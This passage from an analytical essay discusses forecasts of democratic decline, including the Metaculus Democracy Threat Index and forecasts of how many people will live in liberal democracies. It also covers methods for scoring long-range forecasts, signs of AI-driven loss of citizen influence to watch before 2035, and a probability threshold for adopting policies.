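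Forecasts about the next few years are more detailed. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) combines 39 indicators chosen by Bright Line Watch's political scientists. Each indicator is a specific event that could happen within a two-year period, and the index is the average of the forecast probabilities. There are 153 questions in total, apparently because forecasters consider each indicator for several periods. Bright Line Watch's examples include a losing presidential candidate refusing to concede and an official telling federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order. A few indicators are closely related to responsiveness, such as the government approving a $5 billion merger after someone spends $1 million on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president.

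The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the index's expected level for 2027–28 peaked at 47 percent in late 2025 and then fell to 39 percent. That figure is the average probability of the events on the index's list, and a bad event counts no more than a mild one, so it is not the probability that American democracy will end.

Critics object that the political scientists who chose the questions lean left and looked for things the Trump administration might do. The blog's example is the cryptocurrency wording, since Democrats have not used that route so far. The blog also argues that the index's scores for 2021–2024 are unreliable, because the questions were written in 2025, when that year's threats were on the writers' minds. Changes in the forecasts since then are more trustworthy, because the questions have stayed the same. But the forecasts don't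 extend past 2028, so the index is more useful as an early warning than as a forecast for 2050.

Metaculus has also tried to look much further ahead. In 2022 it began asking how many people would live in liberal democracies up to a century later. The forecasts in Metaculus' *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world* stood as follows in December 2024:

| Year | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
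|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 978 million | 1.09 billion | 1.27 billion |
| 2032 | 866 million | 1.17 billion | 1.57 billion |
| 2052 | 603 million | 1.27 billion | 2.33 billion |
| 2122 | 123 million | 1.38 billion | 4.01 billion |

The number for 2025 was about 600 million. One miss proves little, since a quarter of outcomes should fall below the 25th percentile, but this miss was very large. The world is already at the level that forecasters considered a fairly bad result for 2052.

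Much of the shortfall comes from the United States, whose roughly 340 million people dropped out of the count when V-Dem stopped classing the country as a liberal democracy. In 2022, Metaculus summarised the reasoning of its most accurate forecasters, who mentioned that turmoil around the 2024 election could lead to the United States losing that status, but they gave this possibility too little weight. For 2052, they expected India to be a liberal democracy, but saw a significant chance that whoever controlled advanced technology would impose their will on others.

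Very few forecasts are about 2050 itself. Bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have given the United States an 82 percent chance of still being a democracy in 2050. Like all the other forecasts here, that one is about democracy, not how responsive elites are to median citizens.

### Scoring a forecast before 2050

Metaculus offered $8,000 for accurate forecasts about 2023 and another $8,000 for 2025. For the three later dates it offered $4,000 in total, for good comments. This was sensible, since nobody will work hard now for a prize in 2052, but it gave long-range forecasters no reward for accuracy.

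One substitute is to reward people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. This method gives people a reason to think carefully and can produce results in weeks, but it can't expose a mistake that everyone shares, and it may reward people for keeping an unusual but correct view to themselves.

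Another approach is to compare today's forecasts with better-informed ones made later. Suppose a forecaster says f in 2026 and a panel says q in 2035. If the panel's probabilities are reliable, the forecaster's expected Brier score in 2050 is:

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same for everyone, so the forecaster closest to the panel in 2035 also has the best expected score in 2050. If the panel says 45 percent, for example, someone who said 30 percent can expect a score of 0.27, and someone who said 10 percent can expect 0.37. The method is only as reliable as the panel's estimate. The panel would have to be made up of new people, because those who made forecasts in 2026 might be reluctant to admit that they were wrong.

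Forecasters can also check their estimates for consistency without waiting for the outcome. Anyone who says 30 percent today but expects to say 45 percent by 2030 should say 45 percent now. The probabilities that responsiveness will fall, stay level or rise should add up to 100 percent. An overall estimate should also match the one implied by its parts, but it often doesn't when people estimate the two a week apart.

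Short-range questions also help. Someone who accurately forecast the Threat Index, union membership and AI taxes up to 2030 deserves some extra trust, though skill over four years may not carry over to 24. All these methods work better if the forecaster writes down the resolution criteria and the reasons for each input, so that others can later see which part failed.

### A number or a range?

For a single bet, only the average probability matters, so someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent should bet as if it were 30 percent. A forecaster who refuses to name a number can't be scored.

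When many outcomes depend on the same unknown, their average probability doesn't show how likely they are to happen together. Suppose ten democracies each have a 30 percent chance of a fall in responsiveness. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten avoid a fall is about 3 percent. Now suppose the chance is either 10 percent for every country or 50 percent for every country, depending on how AI develops, and that both cases are equally likely. Each country still has a 30 percent chance of a fall, but the chance that all ten avoid one is now about 17 percent. Falls in all or nearly all of them also become more likely. This difference matters to a government worried about losing most of its democratic allies at once.

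A useful forecast therefore gives a central number, for scoring, and a range with the assumptions behind it. In the worked example, the central number is 30 percent and the range is 16 to 58 percent. A figure like 31.4 percent would be more precise than the inputs justify, and a range of 0 to 100 percent would be uninformative. The ends of the 16 to 58 percent range are less plausible than the middle because they require both varied inputs to be extreme in the same direction. But the range is also too narrow, because it holds the third input at 10 percent and doesn't account for the possibility that the question was divided up in the wrong way.

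### What to watch before 2035

The estimate should change as evidence arrives, and it is better to decide in advance what would change it. Otherwise people will treat routine events, such as a scandal or an election held on time, as confirmation of the pessimism or optimism they started with.

| What happens by 2035 | What it should do to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Workers' share of American output falls below 50 percent, which economists expected only by 2050 | Raise it, because deep automation is coming early |
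| AI can do nearly all office work, but employment has hardly changed | Lower it, because employers are slower than AI developers |
| A democracy lets machines make arrests or use force without officers who could refuse | Raise it, even if most people still have jobs |
| Strikes at automated ports and power stations fail, and governments then ignore the strikers' other demands | Raise it, because lost leverage is costing people influence |
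| Parliaments pass large taxes on AI profits despite united opposition from the industry | Lower it, because votes still beat money on the central issue |
| Responsiveness falls most in the countries and regions that automated first | Raise it considerably |
| Responsiveness falls just as much where there has been little automation | Raise the chance of a fall, but lower the share of it due to automation |
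| Legislators follow local opinion more closely after getting AI summaries of it | Lower it, and raise the chance that responsiveness improves |

How far a sign should move the estimate depends on how much more likely the sign is in one kind of future than in the other. Suppose a large AI tax has a 15 percent chance of passing by 2035 in futures where automation reduces responsiveness, and a 30 percent chance in futures where it doesn't. If the tax passes, a 30 percent estimate that automation will reduce responsiveness should fall to about 18 percent. If it doesn't pass, the estimate should rise only to about 34 percent, because the tax would probably fail in either kind of future.

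Some researchers have begun to build tools for this kind of monitoring. *AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes a pilot index that scores countries on how well placed they are to resist AI's effects, from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. Its ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies, which suggests that the index may mostly measure how democratic countries already are. Its ranking also changes if one multiplies the indicators instead of adding them, so that a country's strengths can't make up for a serious weakness. An index that tracked strikes, police robots and the ownership of AI companies would add more to what V-Dem already publishes.

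No sign on the list is conclusive. The most informative one, a comparison between places that automated early and places that automated late, will also take the longest, because researchers need several years of laws and surveys from each place. By 2035 they may have only a few cases.

### Choosing policies without agreeing on the number

Governments don't need to settle on 16 or 58 percent before they do anything. A policy is worth adopting, on this ground alone, if:

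P(fall) > cost / (harm × share of the harm it prevents)

Suppose a fall in responsiveness would do 20 units of harm. A policy that prevents half of that harm and has drawbacks equal to 1 unit is worth adopting if the chance of a fall is above 10 percent, so people at both ends of the range should support it. A policy that prevents 80 percent of the harm and has drawbacks equal to 8 units is worth adopting only if the chance is above 50 percent. Nobody can measure these units well, but the example shows that arguments about the probability matter for the second policy and not for the first.

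Rules on who may command automated police and soldiers, and who may change their software, would probably cost little while few such machines exist, and they would also be useful against an ordinary coup. A repeated study of public opinion and policy would also cost little. It wouldn't protect anyone directly, but without it citizens might not find out that they had lost influence until they tried to use it.

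Some policies can adjust automatically to how far automation goes. A parliament could pass a law now that starts paying citizens a share of AI profits if workers' share of national income falls below a set level. The law would cost almost nothing if automation stays limited. If automation is deep, citizens wouldn't have to campaign for the payments when they have less leverage, although a later parliament could still repeal the law. Giving people shares they own outright would be harder to undo but would cost more at the start.

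Measures against other causes of decline, such as independent election officials and fairly drawn districts, also make sense at any probability in the range. They help whether the threat to responsiveness comes from AI or from a president who has no interest in being responsive.

Stopping or heavily slowing automation could deprive people of a great deal of income and medical progress, and a country acting alone might lose its industries without changing the outcome. As a way of protecting citizens' influence, it makes sense only to someone whose probability is near the top of the range, or who thinks the loss of influence would be permanent. Permanence deserves some weight, because citizens who had lost their influence would have little power to win it back. There may be other reasons to slow AI, including its physical dangers, but they need separate estimates.
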